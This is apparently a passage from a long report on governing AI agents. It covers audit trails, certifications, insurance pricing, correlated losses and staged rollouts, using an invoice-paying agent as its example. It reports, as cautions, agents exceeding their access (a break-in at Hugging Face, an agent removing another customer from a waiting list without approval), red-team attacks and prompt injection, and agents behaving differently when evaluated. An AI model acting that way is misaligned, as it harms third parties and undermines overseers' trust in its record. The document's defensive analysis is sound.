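APRA also criticises auditors' usual practice of examining a sample of cases or a single date, which suits a model poorly because its behaviour varies and can drift. Few of the firms APRA examined had continuous monitoring that would detect such changes. The FCA also wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for agents, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

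This criticism applies more to the agent than to a limit outside it. A payment cap is ordinary software that treats every payment over £50,000 the same way. An auditor can test it a few times, check that nobody changed it between tests, and be fairly confident about the rest of the year. No comparable test would show that the agent will always refuse a bad invoice. A company that relies on outside limits is easier to audit, although the auditor must still check that the agent has no other way to pay.

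Some audit teams may be unable to do even this. APRA found that many internal audit and risk functions lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially agents, and that their checks often came after deployment.

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, a chief auditor who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates must raise it with senior management, and then with the board if senior management doesn't resolve it. The auditor doesn't resolve the risk personally. An auditor who helped approve an agent would later have to judge their own decision.

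This standard assumes that somebody has stated both the risk and the tolerance for it. If the project team never defined the worst case, the chief auditor can't show that management accepted too much risk. The auditor can report only that nobody knows how much it accepted, which a board may find more alarming.

### Following one payment

An auditor usually picks individual transactions and follows each one through the records. Suppose Priya, in accounts, starts the invoice agent at 9:00 on 3 June. The company's identity system issues a token that names Priya, the running agent and the task. At 9:04 the agent opens an invoice and sends the payment system a request to pay £3,200, and the agent's log records the request.

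The payment system makes its own record of the matching purchase order, the manager who approved the invoice and the supplier's bank account on file. It adds £3,200 to the day's total, confirms that the total is below £50,000 and sends the payment. The bank returns a reference number. The next morning a colleague checks the day's payments before the cap resets.

The auditor can trace a payment from the bank's reference number back to Priya only if every system records the same task number. If the payment system records only "invoice agent" for the payment, the auditor can't tell which task caused it or who started that task. The auditor should also get the list of payments from the bank, because the agent's log would leave out any payment the agent failed to record.

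Commercial products supply part of this trail. For each tool the agent uses, Claude Cowork can stream a record to the customer showing the user, the session, the details of the request, whether it succeeded and how long it took. But Clinton acknowledged in July 2026 that Cowork activity did not yet appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. The customer has to set up the stream and keep the results, and a company that sets it up in September will have no such records for June. The stream also can't show what happened inside the payment system, so the customer has to keep those records too.

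### What ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 test

Companies often offer a certificate or an independent report as evidence that they control their AI. The three certificates and reports most relevant to agents test different things.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certifier checks that the organisation sets its own criteria for AI risk, assesses its systems against them and decides how to treat the risks it finds. Designated managers must approve the residual risks, but the organisation decides how much risk to accept. Clinton reports that companies already certified for information security under ISO 27001 can often add ISO/IEC 42001 certification with their current auditor.

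An independent accountant writes a SOC 2 report after examining a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, other matters such as privacy and availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The Type 2 report therefore comes closest to answering the auditor's question. But the accountant tests only the controls that the company describes, so if the description omits the daily cap, the report won't cover it. A software vendor's SOC 2 report covers the vendor's systems, not how much access a customer has given the agent.

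AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for AI agents by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Testers review policies and safeguards, and they also try to make the agent leak data, misuse a tool or otherwise fail. They repeat these tests during the year.

| | Main subject | Evidence over time | Stated maximum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI risk | Regular follow-up audits of the management system | Not required, though managers must accept residual risks |
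| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls a company describes worked | Covers the whole period | Not required, though a company can include a cap among its controls |
| AIUC-1 | How an agent and its safeguards stand up to tests | Repeated tests | Not required |

A company could therefore pass all three and still run the invoice agent without a daily cap. Its managers might have accepted the risk without putting a figure on it, its SOC 2 report might cover only other controls, and the agent might have resisted every test attack. A risk manager who receives these documents should still ask for the maximum loss, the control that enforces it and proof that the control worked throughout the period. Adding the cap to the controls in the next SOC 2 report may be the simplest way to get that proof.

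AIUC also sells insurance for agents, so it has a commercial interest in wide adoption of its standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a report led by AIUC, advises insurers to consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against. It points out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. An insurer has good reason to want strict tests because it pays for failures, but one that also wants many customers to earn its certificate has a reason to make the tests easier. A buyer should therefore ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

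## Insurers: a maximum loss, and losses that do not arrive together

The finance director can accept a £50,000 loss from the invoice agent, or the company can pay an insurer to bear it. Like the risk manager, the insurer asks how much the agent could lose. The insurer also needs to know how many of its other customers would have losses at the same time, and nobody inside the company can tell it that.

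### Six conditions for insurance

An insurer that covers 1,000 buildings against fire can predict roughly how many will burn, though not which ones, so it can charge every owner a modest premium and pay the few who have a fire. In 1982, Berliner listed eight conditions for this to work, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses into six. The paper doesn't assess an agent whose worst case nobody has defined, so the last column of the table is an inference from its conditions.

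| Condition | What it requires | An agent with no defined worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Random loss | The loss happens by chance | Can pass, since the company doesn't plan the agent's mistakes |
| Assessable risk | The insurer can estimate how often losses happen and how large they are | Fails, because nobody can estimate the size |
| Independent losses | One customer's loss doesn't make other customers' losses more likely | Depends on what the insurer's other customers use |
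| Limited maximum loss | There is a most that the insurer could have to pay | Fails, unless the policy sets a limit |
| Workable premium | The customer can afford a price that the insurer will accept | Doubtful, because the insurer must charge for the unknown |
| No intentional loss or moral hazard | The customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose, or take less care because it has insurance | Doubtful, because insurance weakens the company's reason to limit the agent |

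An agent limited only by its instructions most clearly fails the requirement that a risk be assessable. An incident might cost $10,000 or $10 million, and the insurer has no basis for choosing between those estimates.

The failure on maximum loss is easier to fix, because an insurer can write a limit into the policy. For this reason, Leung and colleagues count false statements by AI systems as a risk with a limited maximum. An insurer could likewise cover an agent with no defined worst case by promising to pay at most $5 million. But this limits only the insurer's loss. If the agent does $30 million of damage, the company bears the other $25 million, and its risk manager still can't say how much risk the company has accepted.

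Leung and colleagues also warn against buying insurance in place of better design. They found no product that expressly covered or excluded the combination of three properties that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent. They advise companies to remove one of those properties first and treat insurance as a supplement.

### What underwriters ask

An underwriter decides whether an insurer will offer cover and at what price. Trout and colleagues suggest questions about the agent:

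- Does it deal with customers or only with staff?
- Does it recommend actions or carry them out, and how much do people oversee it?
- Does it work alone or with other agents?
- Does it handle text, code, images or speech, and does it use tools?
- How open-ended is its job, and how much does it change the material it receives?

They expect questions about people to be among the most useful. The underwriter should find out who manages AI risk, what powers they have, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. The company should also supply evidence, such as test logs, access settings, near-miss reports and records of how often human reviewers overrule the agent.

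Legal commentary on Mondaq, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, adds two questions: whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, and whether the company has written down what the system must not do. Insurers are starting to treat supervised and fully autonomous systems differently, and companies with poor answers may get less cover or pay more for it.

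A company that misdescribes its use of AI on an insurance application may give the insurer an argument for cancelling the policy when a serious claim arrives, according to National Law Review. A company with no inventory of its agents can't be sure its description is accurate.

Trout and colleagues do not include the largest possible loss in their list of questions. They would estimate it through red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to see how badly it can fail. The testers might try to extract the most sensitive data the agent can reach or get it to make an unauthorised payment. Other tests imitate normal use to estimate how often the agent fails.

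Red teaming is weaker evidence of a maximum loss than Trout and colleagues suggest. If testers trick an agent into paying out $300,000, the worst case is at least $300,000, but a better attacker might get more. A payment cap gives the insurer an upper limit, and testers can then focus on trying to get past it.

### The price of an unknown severity

Trout and colleagues combine the estimates in a simplified formula:

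$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Severity is the cost of an incident, and probability is the chance of one per unit of exposure. Exposure measures how much the company uses the agent. The next two terms raise or lower the price based on the system's design and industry. The accumulation term adds a charge for the chance that one cause leads to losses for many customers.

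Suppose a bank wants to insure an agent that handles payments. An incident would cost $2 million, and the chance of one is 0.5 per cent for every million tasks. The agent performs 4 million tasks a year, so the expected loss is $2 million × 0.005 × 4, or $40,000 a year.

The insurer multiplies by 0.8 because the agent has good safeguards, which gives $32,000. It then multiplies by 1.5 because mistakes in finance are expensive, and by 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $60,000. To keep 20 per cent of the premium as profit, it divides by 0.8 and charges $75,000.

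Without the severity, the other figures show only that the premium should be 3.75 per cent of the cost of an incident. If the bank cannot narrow that cost further than $200,000 to $20 million, the premium could be anywhere from $7,500 to $750,000.

A policy limit lets the insurer set a premium even if the bank can't show how much an incident would cost. If the policy pays at most $5 million, the insurer can assume that every incident will cost the full $5 million and charge $187,500 a year. That is $112,500 more than the bank would pay if it could show that an incident costs $2 million.

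An insurer needs to know the maximum loss even when it has a good estimate of severity. An agent that loses $2 million in one year out of 50 has an expected loss of $40,000 a year. So does an agent that loses $40 million in one year out of 1,000. If every other term is the same, the formula gives both agents the same premium, but the insurer needs twenty times as much money available to cover the second agent's bad year. Trout and colleagues warn more generally that rare, very large losses would force insurers to hold more capital and charge more.

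The probability is hard to estimate too, because agents are new and change quickly, but insurers have priced new technology before. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. A government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000, but a later study found the insurers' estimate roughly right. The insurers sold policies with fixed limits, so they could survive misjudging how bad an accident would be.

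### Pricing each task from its record

The formula sets a single annual price for each agent. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing each task separately, because the same agent can be harmless in a test system but ruinous in a bank's live records. They call this trace-economic underwriting, where a trace is the record of everything the agent did during a task.

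The method first uses software to sort each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. The software then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly the agent caused it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing scores zero. Finally, the software combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the claim.

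Fixed rules produce all of these figures, so a customer who disputes a price can check them. The premium is

$$P = (1 + \theta)\,E[L] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}(L)$$

where $E[L]$ is the expected claim and $\theta$ is a markup. $\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}$ is the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses, and $\lambda$ sets how much the insurer charges for them. This extra charge still can't replace a maximum. For both agents in the earlier example, the average over the worst 5 per cent of years is $800,000, although one could lose $2 million and the other $40 million.

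Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. Prices based on traces were wrong by an average of $569 per task, compared with $17,700 for prices based only on which product the customer used. With one price per product, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers would stop buying, and the price would rise for everyone who stayed.

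This result probably overstates how well the pricing method works, because the researchers generated the simulated losses with the same rules they used to build the method.

The second test used 1,000 real traces of coding agents. More accurate prices did not reduce the losses, but when the researchers used the scores to decide which tasks to interrupt, the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses fell by 72 per cent. This required reviewing 18.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 51.3 per cent for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection.

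Experts checked 300 of the cost labels and accepted 295 unchanged, which supports the rules. However, the dollar amounts come from public incidents rather than insurers' claims. The scores are also only modest predictors. They rank the more dangerous of two traces higher about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A leak like the customer-case agent's could also get the zero score for reading, because opening a web page looks like reading even when it sends data out.

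The proposal applies only to agents in a defined role, with a set type of task and limited permissions. The researchers prove that an insurer needs a minimum number of comparable past tasks before it can rely on trace-based prices. This number grows with the variety of things the agent might do and with the fourth power of the largest possible claim. If that claim doubles and everything else stays the same, the insurer needs 16 times as many past tasks.

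Xu and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent isn't insurable by itself. On this view, an insurer could cover an agent that only matches invoices to purchase orders, but should wait before covering a general assistant with access to the whole accounts department. This agrees with the architect's case for task-scoped authority, although the reasoning is based on statistics rather than security.

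### When many customers lose at once

A company that has fully defined its agent's worst case can still have trouble getting insurance because of accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured organisations at once.

Suppose an insurer has 100 policyholders, each with a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 million in a year. It expects to pay 100 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically is from that average, is $7 million. The chance of eight or more claims in a year is less than 1 in 1,000, so $35 million, enough for seven claims, would cover almost any year.

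If all the losses share one cause, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but the standard deviation is $70 million. It pays nothing in 49 years out of 50. In the other year, all 100 policyholders claim and it owes $500 million, which would bankrupt an insurer that had set aside $35 million.

Agents at many companies could fail at the same time because they run on the same underlying models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the models that companies build on, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively agreeable, and withdrew it about a week later. A similar update that caused a model to make more payment errors could affect thousands of companies before anyone noticed.

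Losses can also arrive together for reasons other than a shared model. Three cloud companies provide about 60 per cent of the computing that agents run on, and a court ruling could make many companies liable on the same day for something their agents had been doing for months.

Selling more policies doesn't solve this problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves this for a large group of agents built on one model. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, split each agent's loss into a shared part and an individual part. The shared part is $M$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. The individual parts are independent of each other and average $\mu$.

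The proof concerns the average loss per agent in the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5 per cent of years. If $q$ is the share of outcomes that counts as the worst, and $p$ is no larger than $q$, then as the number of agents grows this average approaches

$$\frac{Mp}{q} + \mu$$

The result doesn't depend on the number of agents, so adding more can't lower it. In the example, $M$ is $5 million, $p$ is 2 per cent and $\mu$ is zero, so the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years is $2 million per policyholder, whether the insurer has 100 policyholders or 10,000.

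If the losses were independent, the same average would be about $270,000 with 100 policyholders and about $115,000 with 10,000, and it would keep falling towards the expected loss of $100,000 as more joined. Growth therefore makes an insurer safer when its customers' losses are independent, but not when they share a cause.

The theorem shows what follows if a shared shock can happen, but Nagaraj and Lee don't estimate how likely or costly one is. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable. Model providers run several different models, and most application developers keep a second provider ready. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many companies' agents, but none has caused a major loss. A second provider helps more in an outage than after a mistake, though, because switching models doesn't recover money the first one has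 already sent to the wrong supplier.

Insurers now deal with this risk mainly by excluding failures at model providers and by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The exclusion is hard to apply because, after a loss, the insurer has to establish whether the model or the customer's own set-up was at fault, which may mean rerunning the same prompts on the bare model. Without good logs, the insurer and the customer will probably argue about the cause of the loss instead of the policy's wording.

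Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the losses many customers suffer when one provider fails. They expect companies to begin by spreading their work across providers. Groups of similar companies might later insure each other. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose value when a specified disaster happens. But nobody has agreed how to measure an AI disaster for these bonds. They rank a government guarantee as least likely to come soon.

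A limit outside the agent also helps here. If each of the 100 policyholders caps its agent's losses at $500,000, a failure that hits all of them costs the insurer $50 million instead of $500 million. The caps hold even if every agent uses the same faulty model, because the payment systems enforce them. The benefit would shrink if all the policyholders used the same payment software and it failed too.

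### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

The wording of most existing policies neither includes nor excludes AI losses, so any cover for agents is silent coverage, meaning the policy may pay without mentioning AI. Trout and colleagues put more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents in this category as of March 2026.

National Law Review gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a critical detail during a medical consultation. The doctor misses the error, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. This looks like ordinary malpractice, so the doctor's professional liability policy should pay. If the false note instead goes into a prescription without anyone reading it, coverage is less clear, because the policy covers professional services and a professional may not have provided one.

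Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, companies claimed on policies written without malware in mind. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, later required insurers to state whether their property policies covered cyber losses.

Some insurers are now removing coverage for AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury to other people and damage to their property.

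- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, that arise from generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes claims that arise from a company's products or finished work.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" exclusion, which removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Berkley wrote it for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes, among others. Read literally, it could exclude a claim over an accountant's bad advice if a supplier's AI agent had prepared one of the figures. National Law Review notes that such broad wording may backfire, because courts resolve ambiguity against the insurer.

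The ISO exclusions matter less for the invoice agent than for an agent that controls machinery or publishes advertisements. A general liability policy wouldn't normally cover money the company sent to the wrong supplier, whether or not AI was involved.

To see how far exclusions have spread, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products: 14 that offer AI cover, six ordinary types of policy and six actual or expected exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations using insurers' public statements, regulatory filings and the trade press, with AI models helping them find sources. If they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more cautious reading.

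| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | – |

Insurers disagree about covering agents in particular. The researchers recorded five products that cover agents going rogue, three that exclude it and two where the position is unclear. One insurer could therefore cover a company for this threat while another excludes it.

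For these figures, Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product's web page named it. The contract might contain exceptions, so they treat 52.7 per cent as an upper bound. Their companion study of 3,054 reported incidents found little connection between the threats insurers cover and those that occur. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, which caused none of the incidents. Only three cover fraud using faked voices or video, the most frequent recent threat.

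Cyber insurers have mostly responded differently from Berkley. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal that draws on eight executives and on analysts, found that insurers were mainly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said customers want AI risks included in broad cyber policies. Both companies sell this insurance, so they have a reason to reassure buyers, but *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the disputes law firm Stewarts, also finds that AI exclusions aren't yet common in cyber policies, and reports that blanket exclusions are appearing in general liability policies instead.

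Insurers may therefore cover losses caused by agents, depending on the type of policy and how the loss happens. If an outside agent attacks a company's systems, the company has a fairly good claim on its cyber policy, because these policies cover unauthorised access whoever is responsible. The company that runs the agent has a weaker claim.

The hardest cases are those with no attacker, where an agent causes a loss using access that the company deliberately gave it, as the invoice agent would if it renewed the document-signing subscription. A policy that requires a security breach might not pay, because nobody broke in or stole a password. According to Claims Journal, insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that hit many organisations at once and for agents that work as designed but make a costly decision. The second exclusion would remove cover for much of what worries the company's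 risk manager.

Even if the policy covers the loss, the payout may depend on how the insurer counts events. Stewarts observe that thousands of an agent's actions might count as one event or as many. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong payments of $3,000 each, and the company must bear the first $10,000 of every event. The company can claim $2.99 million if the payments count as one event, but nothing if they count as 1,000, because each is below $10,000. The company should ask the insurer to define an event in the policy before the agent goes live, since a daily cap on the agent's payments wouldn't settle how they are counted.

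## The case for approving in stages

A payment cap suits the invoice agent because its job is narrow and all its payments go through one system. Many companies want agents that do broader work, whose worst case may be impossible to define. A fixed gate, a single review that an agent passes only once its worst case is fully defined, would keep these agents out of production. The alternative is a staged rollout, in which an agent starts with few users or powers and gains more as evidence accumulates.

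### The objections to a fixed gate

Conventional risk management expects a company to assess each new activity before it starts, with its scope "fully enumerated". According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with a broad job don't fit this model. Many never get past experiments because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't "characterise or guarantee". *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which approaches the problem through testing, similarly states that an agent's reasoning, tools and outside data interact to produce failures that "cannot be easily enumerated or predicted".

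In an August example from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what they had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. A reviewer who had listed data leaks and wrong payments as risks could easily have missed this kind of harm to another customer.

The usual way to get a broad agent approved is to restrict it until it fits a traditional assessment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that this works for many jobs, but the agents that pass do narrow, procedural tasks, and a general "digital worker" would not fit. Reviewers could instead approve each plan the agent proposes, rather than approve the agent once. A person would still have to take responsibility for each plan, because nobody can punish an agent or hold it accountable as they could an apprentice.

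Others object mainly to the delay. In *The Framework of No*, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, sums up security teams' default response as "Ban it. Approve nothing. Wait for perfect clarity that will never come." He describes committees still considering tools that staff submitted months earlier, and pilots in which three accountants have had a chatbot for half a year without a decision. In another article for SANS, he proposes that security teams "default to yes unless there is clear justification for no".

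Most of Lee's examples are chatbots, whose answers an employee can read before acting on them. The argument is weaker for an agent that can send money, because approving it by mistake could empty an account, which is worse than the productivity lost by mistakenly refusing it. Even under Lee's rule, a reviewer could reasonably count an unlimited loss as a clear justification for saying no.

Clinton shares the worry about refusal but accepts more of the reviewers' case. Refusing approval leads to shadow adoption, in which staff use agents without the organisation's knowledge, and those agents have "zero telemetry and generally no off switch". Clinton rejects zero risk as the goal because "waiting for zero risk means waiting forever", but still wants risk to be "legible and bounded", meaning limited and understandable to the people who accept it.

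Anthropic's experience with its incident-response agent supports both sides. Reviewers had not foreseen that a model upgrade would lead the agent to delegate a code fix, and Clinton later restated the worst case as a code change containing a log line. The original description was incomplete, as critics of a fixed gate would expect. But the possible harm stayed small because the limits on the agent's access and the human review of code still held. Clinton recommends limiting an agent's access and actions rather than relying on what today's model seems able to do.

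### How a staged rollout works

Companies already do something similar with new employees, who get more authority as they prove themselves. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, makes this comparison but warns that agents lack an employee's legal status, moral responsibility and concern for reputation. An employee who does well on probation has reasons to carry on doing well, but an agent's good record may stop being relevant the next time its model is updated.

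Anthropic's default is to enable an agent for a small group, watch its activity, and then expand access. An agent with an administrator's credential can do as much damage with ten users as with a thousand, so limiting the number of users doesn't make a trial safe by itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists other things a trial can limit, including tool types, the number of tool calls, data, running time and budget. The World Economic Forum also recommends spending caps and rate limits, because an agent that keeps replanning the same task can run up a large computing bill.

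Many trials start with an agent that can only read or draft. Drafts show whether its judgement is sound, but not what happens when it acts. The invoice agent might draft 300 perfect payments and still pay a supplier twice when the payment system is slow to reply. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* recommends a further test, called shadow evaluation, when the team needs to check the actual changes, such as whether an agent makes the same one twice. Even a good test environment can't fully replicate production, so the team will learn some things only from live use.

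The team should decide before the trial what results would widen the agent's access and what results would withdraw it. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives exact rules. Every agent starts in the first tier, where it can only read and list information. In the second, it can make changes, but a person must approve the high-risk ones. In the third, it can act, and anomalies are flagged for review. In the top tier, it has full access, and its actions are only audited afterwards.

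Software scores the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, and the agent moves up a tier only if its score stays above a threshold throughout. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety because safety makes up only 20 per cent of the total score. An agent with full marks for everything else and zero for safety would score 80, enough for the second-highest tier.

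The scheme, which runs on a platform that AWS sells, has two weaknesses. Fifty actions is a short record, because an agent that makes a mistake once in every 20 actions on average has about an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 without one. The top tier also has no stated maximum loss. A high score measures how often the agent has behaved well, but a reviewer also needs to know how much damage it could do when it misbehaves.

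A company can also set a separate level for each of an agent's skills, much as Zeltser's matrix does for each kind of action. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent may assess potential customers by itself but may only draft contract terms for a person to use. The hardest part of the design is deciding how results should move a skill from one level to another, and the paper leaves this open.

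*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) goes further in separating what an agent may do from what it can do. Its example is an agent that looks after a company's data and could make repairs alone, but works under supervision because rerunning a job wrongly could corrupt other data. The company can raise or lower the agent's permission without reassessing its ability. That is reasonable while the model stays the same, but the company should reassess the agent after an upgrade like the one to Anthropic's agent.

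### The invoice agent in three stages

Suppose the accounts department introduces the invoice agent in stages. At every stage, the system accepts only payments that meet the architect's conditions. The figures are illustrative.

| | Drafts | Small payments | Routine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | Renewed every 6 months |
| Powers | Prepares payments for a clerk to send | Pays invoices of up to £500 | Pays invoices of up to £5,000 |
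| Daily cap on the agent's payments | £0 | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| Largest payment loss before a person checks | £0 | £2,000 | £50,000 |
| Largest possible leak | Bank details of 50 suppliers | Bank details of 300 suppliers | Bank details of 3,000 suppliers |
| Condition for moving on | 300 drafts without an error, and the payment system blocks every forbidden test payment | 300 payments without an error, and the same tests again | None, as this is the last stage |
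| Trigger for moving back | Any sign of a leak suspends the agent | Any wrong payment, or a new model or tool, returns it to drafts | Any wrong payment, or a new model or tool, returns it to small payments |

The £0 in the drafts column covers only what the agent can do alone. A clerk who sends drafts without reading them could still pay the wrong amount, so the company should keep its usual checks on clerks' payments.

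The stages also change who has to sign. The head of department can accept losses of up to £25,000, so the department can start small payments without waiting for the finance director. Routine payments need the finance director's signature, but by then the director can examine the record of the small payments.

If the agent completes 300 payments in the trial without an error, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, because an agent with a 1 per cent error rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. But at 30 payments a day, an error rate of just under 1 per cent would still mean a wrong payment every three or four days, so the company can't drop the cap just because the trial went well.

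A clean record is even weaker evidence that an agent is safe from attack. A criminal may ignore an agent that can pay only £500, then target it once it can pay £5,000. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so good behaviour during a closely watched trial may not last.

The largest possible loss also depends on the daily check. If the person doing it missed the same mistake every day during the small payments stage, the company could lose £80,000 over 40 working days. A second person who rechecked the payments every Friday would limit the loss to £10,000. Routine payments would need a second check every two days, because losses could reach £250,000 with a weekly one and the board tolerates £100,000.

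Moving the agent back a stage limits future harm but doesn't repair harm already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* warns that restoring an earlier version doesn't undo irreversible effects outside the system. The company might recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the exposure of 50 suppliers' bank details to an attacker. If the agent could cause irreversible harm, the first stage has to be small enough for the company to bear the full loss.

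### Each stage is already a limit

Reviewers who insist on a defined blast radius can argue that this plan provides one. They could approve the drafts stage quickly because its largest possible loss is known. A staged rollout replaces one approval with several, and each requires a limit on the possible damage before the agent moves on.

OpenAI tells security teams to "set a clear expansion gate". Before an agent's reach grows, the team should document credible ways it could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which actions need approval. The World Economic Forum wants a named risk owner to approve each increase in authority, and a new review if the agent's tools or setting change.

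The two sides therefore differ mainly over how complete the definition must be. Critics of a fixed gate are right that nobody can list every way the invoice agent might go wrong, but a £2,000 cap works without such a list because it applies whatever caused the wrong payment. The waiting-list agent is a harder case because a spending cap wouldn't have protected the other customer, and a rule against changing other people's bookings would have helped only if somebody had thought to write it.

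*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a similar case for insurance. It urges insurers to require good controls in return for cover, as they already do for cyber risks, instead of excluding AI. Companies could start with basic controls and improve them. An insurer could follow the same stages, covering small payments under a low policy limit and raising the limit once the cap has held.

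### Trials that nobody finishes

Lee also objects to stages. In the interview that Lee recounts for SANS, Lee and Wade Foster, the head of the software company Zapier, both complain about tools that staff can only partly use. Lee concludes that "half-enablement" causes more frustration and more shadow adoption than no access at all. Lee offers no data, and Zapier has a commercial interest because it sells automation software. But a clerk who still has to send every payment by hand after six months might well look for another tool.

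Staff should have clear rules for when a stage ends and what would widen the agent's powers. OpenAI adds that when a control blocks a task, operators should be able to see which limit stopped it and what evidence would justify an exception. Otherwise people may turn to less governed tools.

The opposite failure is to start with broad access and promise to tighten it later. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do. They don't want to disrupt something useful, so they plan to lock it down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Nandakumara gives no figure for how rarely, and Illumio sells containment products, so it benefits when companies set limits early. Teams do have a reason to leave broad access in place, though, because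 by the time they understand an agent, other people depend on the access they would have to remove.

Nandakumara also advises starting before the definition is complete, with the agent that can reach data the company can't risk losing. The company would write down the three or four things that agent needs to do and enforce that boundary this quarter, which would do more good than a perfect policy next year.

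The company can also make the safer outcome the default. If the credential for small payments expires after eight weeks, the agent goes back to drafting unless somebody renews it.

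## Can the worst case be stated before launch?

Each stage of a rollout needs a stated maximum loss, and a payment cap sets one for the invoice agent. For agents that can take more kinds of action, some computer scientists think nobody can state the worst case in advance, while others have written formulas for it.

Shi and colleagues prove that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether that agent will break its permissions. The proof relies on the halting problem, which established that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker of agents existed. Someone could then write an agent that simulates a chosen program and deletes the company's files only if that program stops. Checking whether the agent is safe would then show whether the program stops, which is impossible to determine for every program. Shi and colleagues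 conclude that this makes "risk pre-quantification impossible".

That conclusion goes further than the proof, which concerns what an agent will try to do. If the agent has no credential that can delete the files, they are safe from it whether or not the simulated program stops, and the reviewer doesn't have to predict anything. The proof does rule out a scanner that could certify every agent by reading its instructions.

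Shi and colleagues also argue that checking each action separately isn't enough, because a harmless-looking action may prepare a harmful one. For example, an agent might list the files in a folder and then delete them. Two formal models from the summer of 2026 are meant to address this problem. One counts what an agent has already done, and the other compares the powers it holds.

### A budget that the agent uses up

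In *Bounded Agents*, the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga proposes giving each agent a damage budget. The company assigns every resource a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much damage its misuse could do, and gives the agent a ceiling. Each action uses up part of the ceiling. Muruaga then defines an agent's maximal blast radius as

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) \cap \{r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i)\}$$

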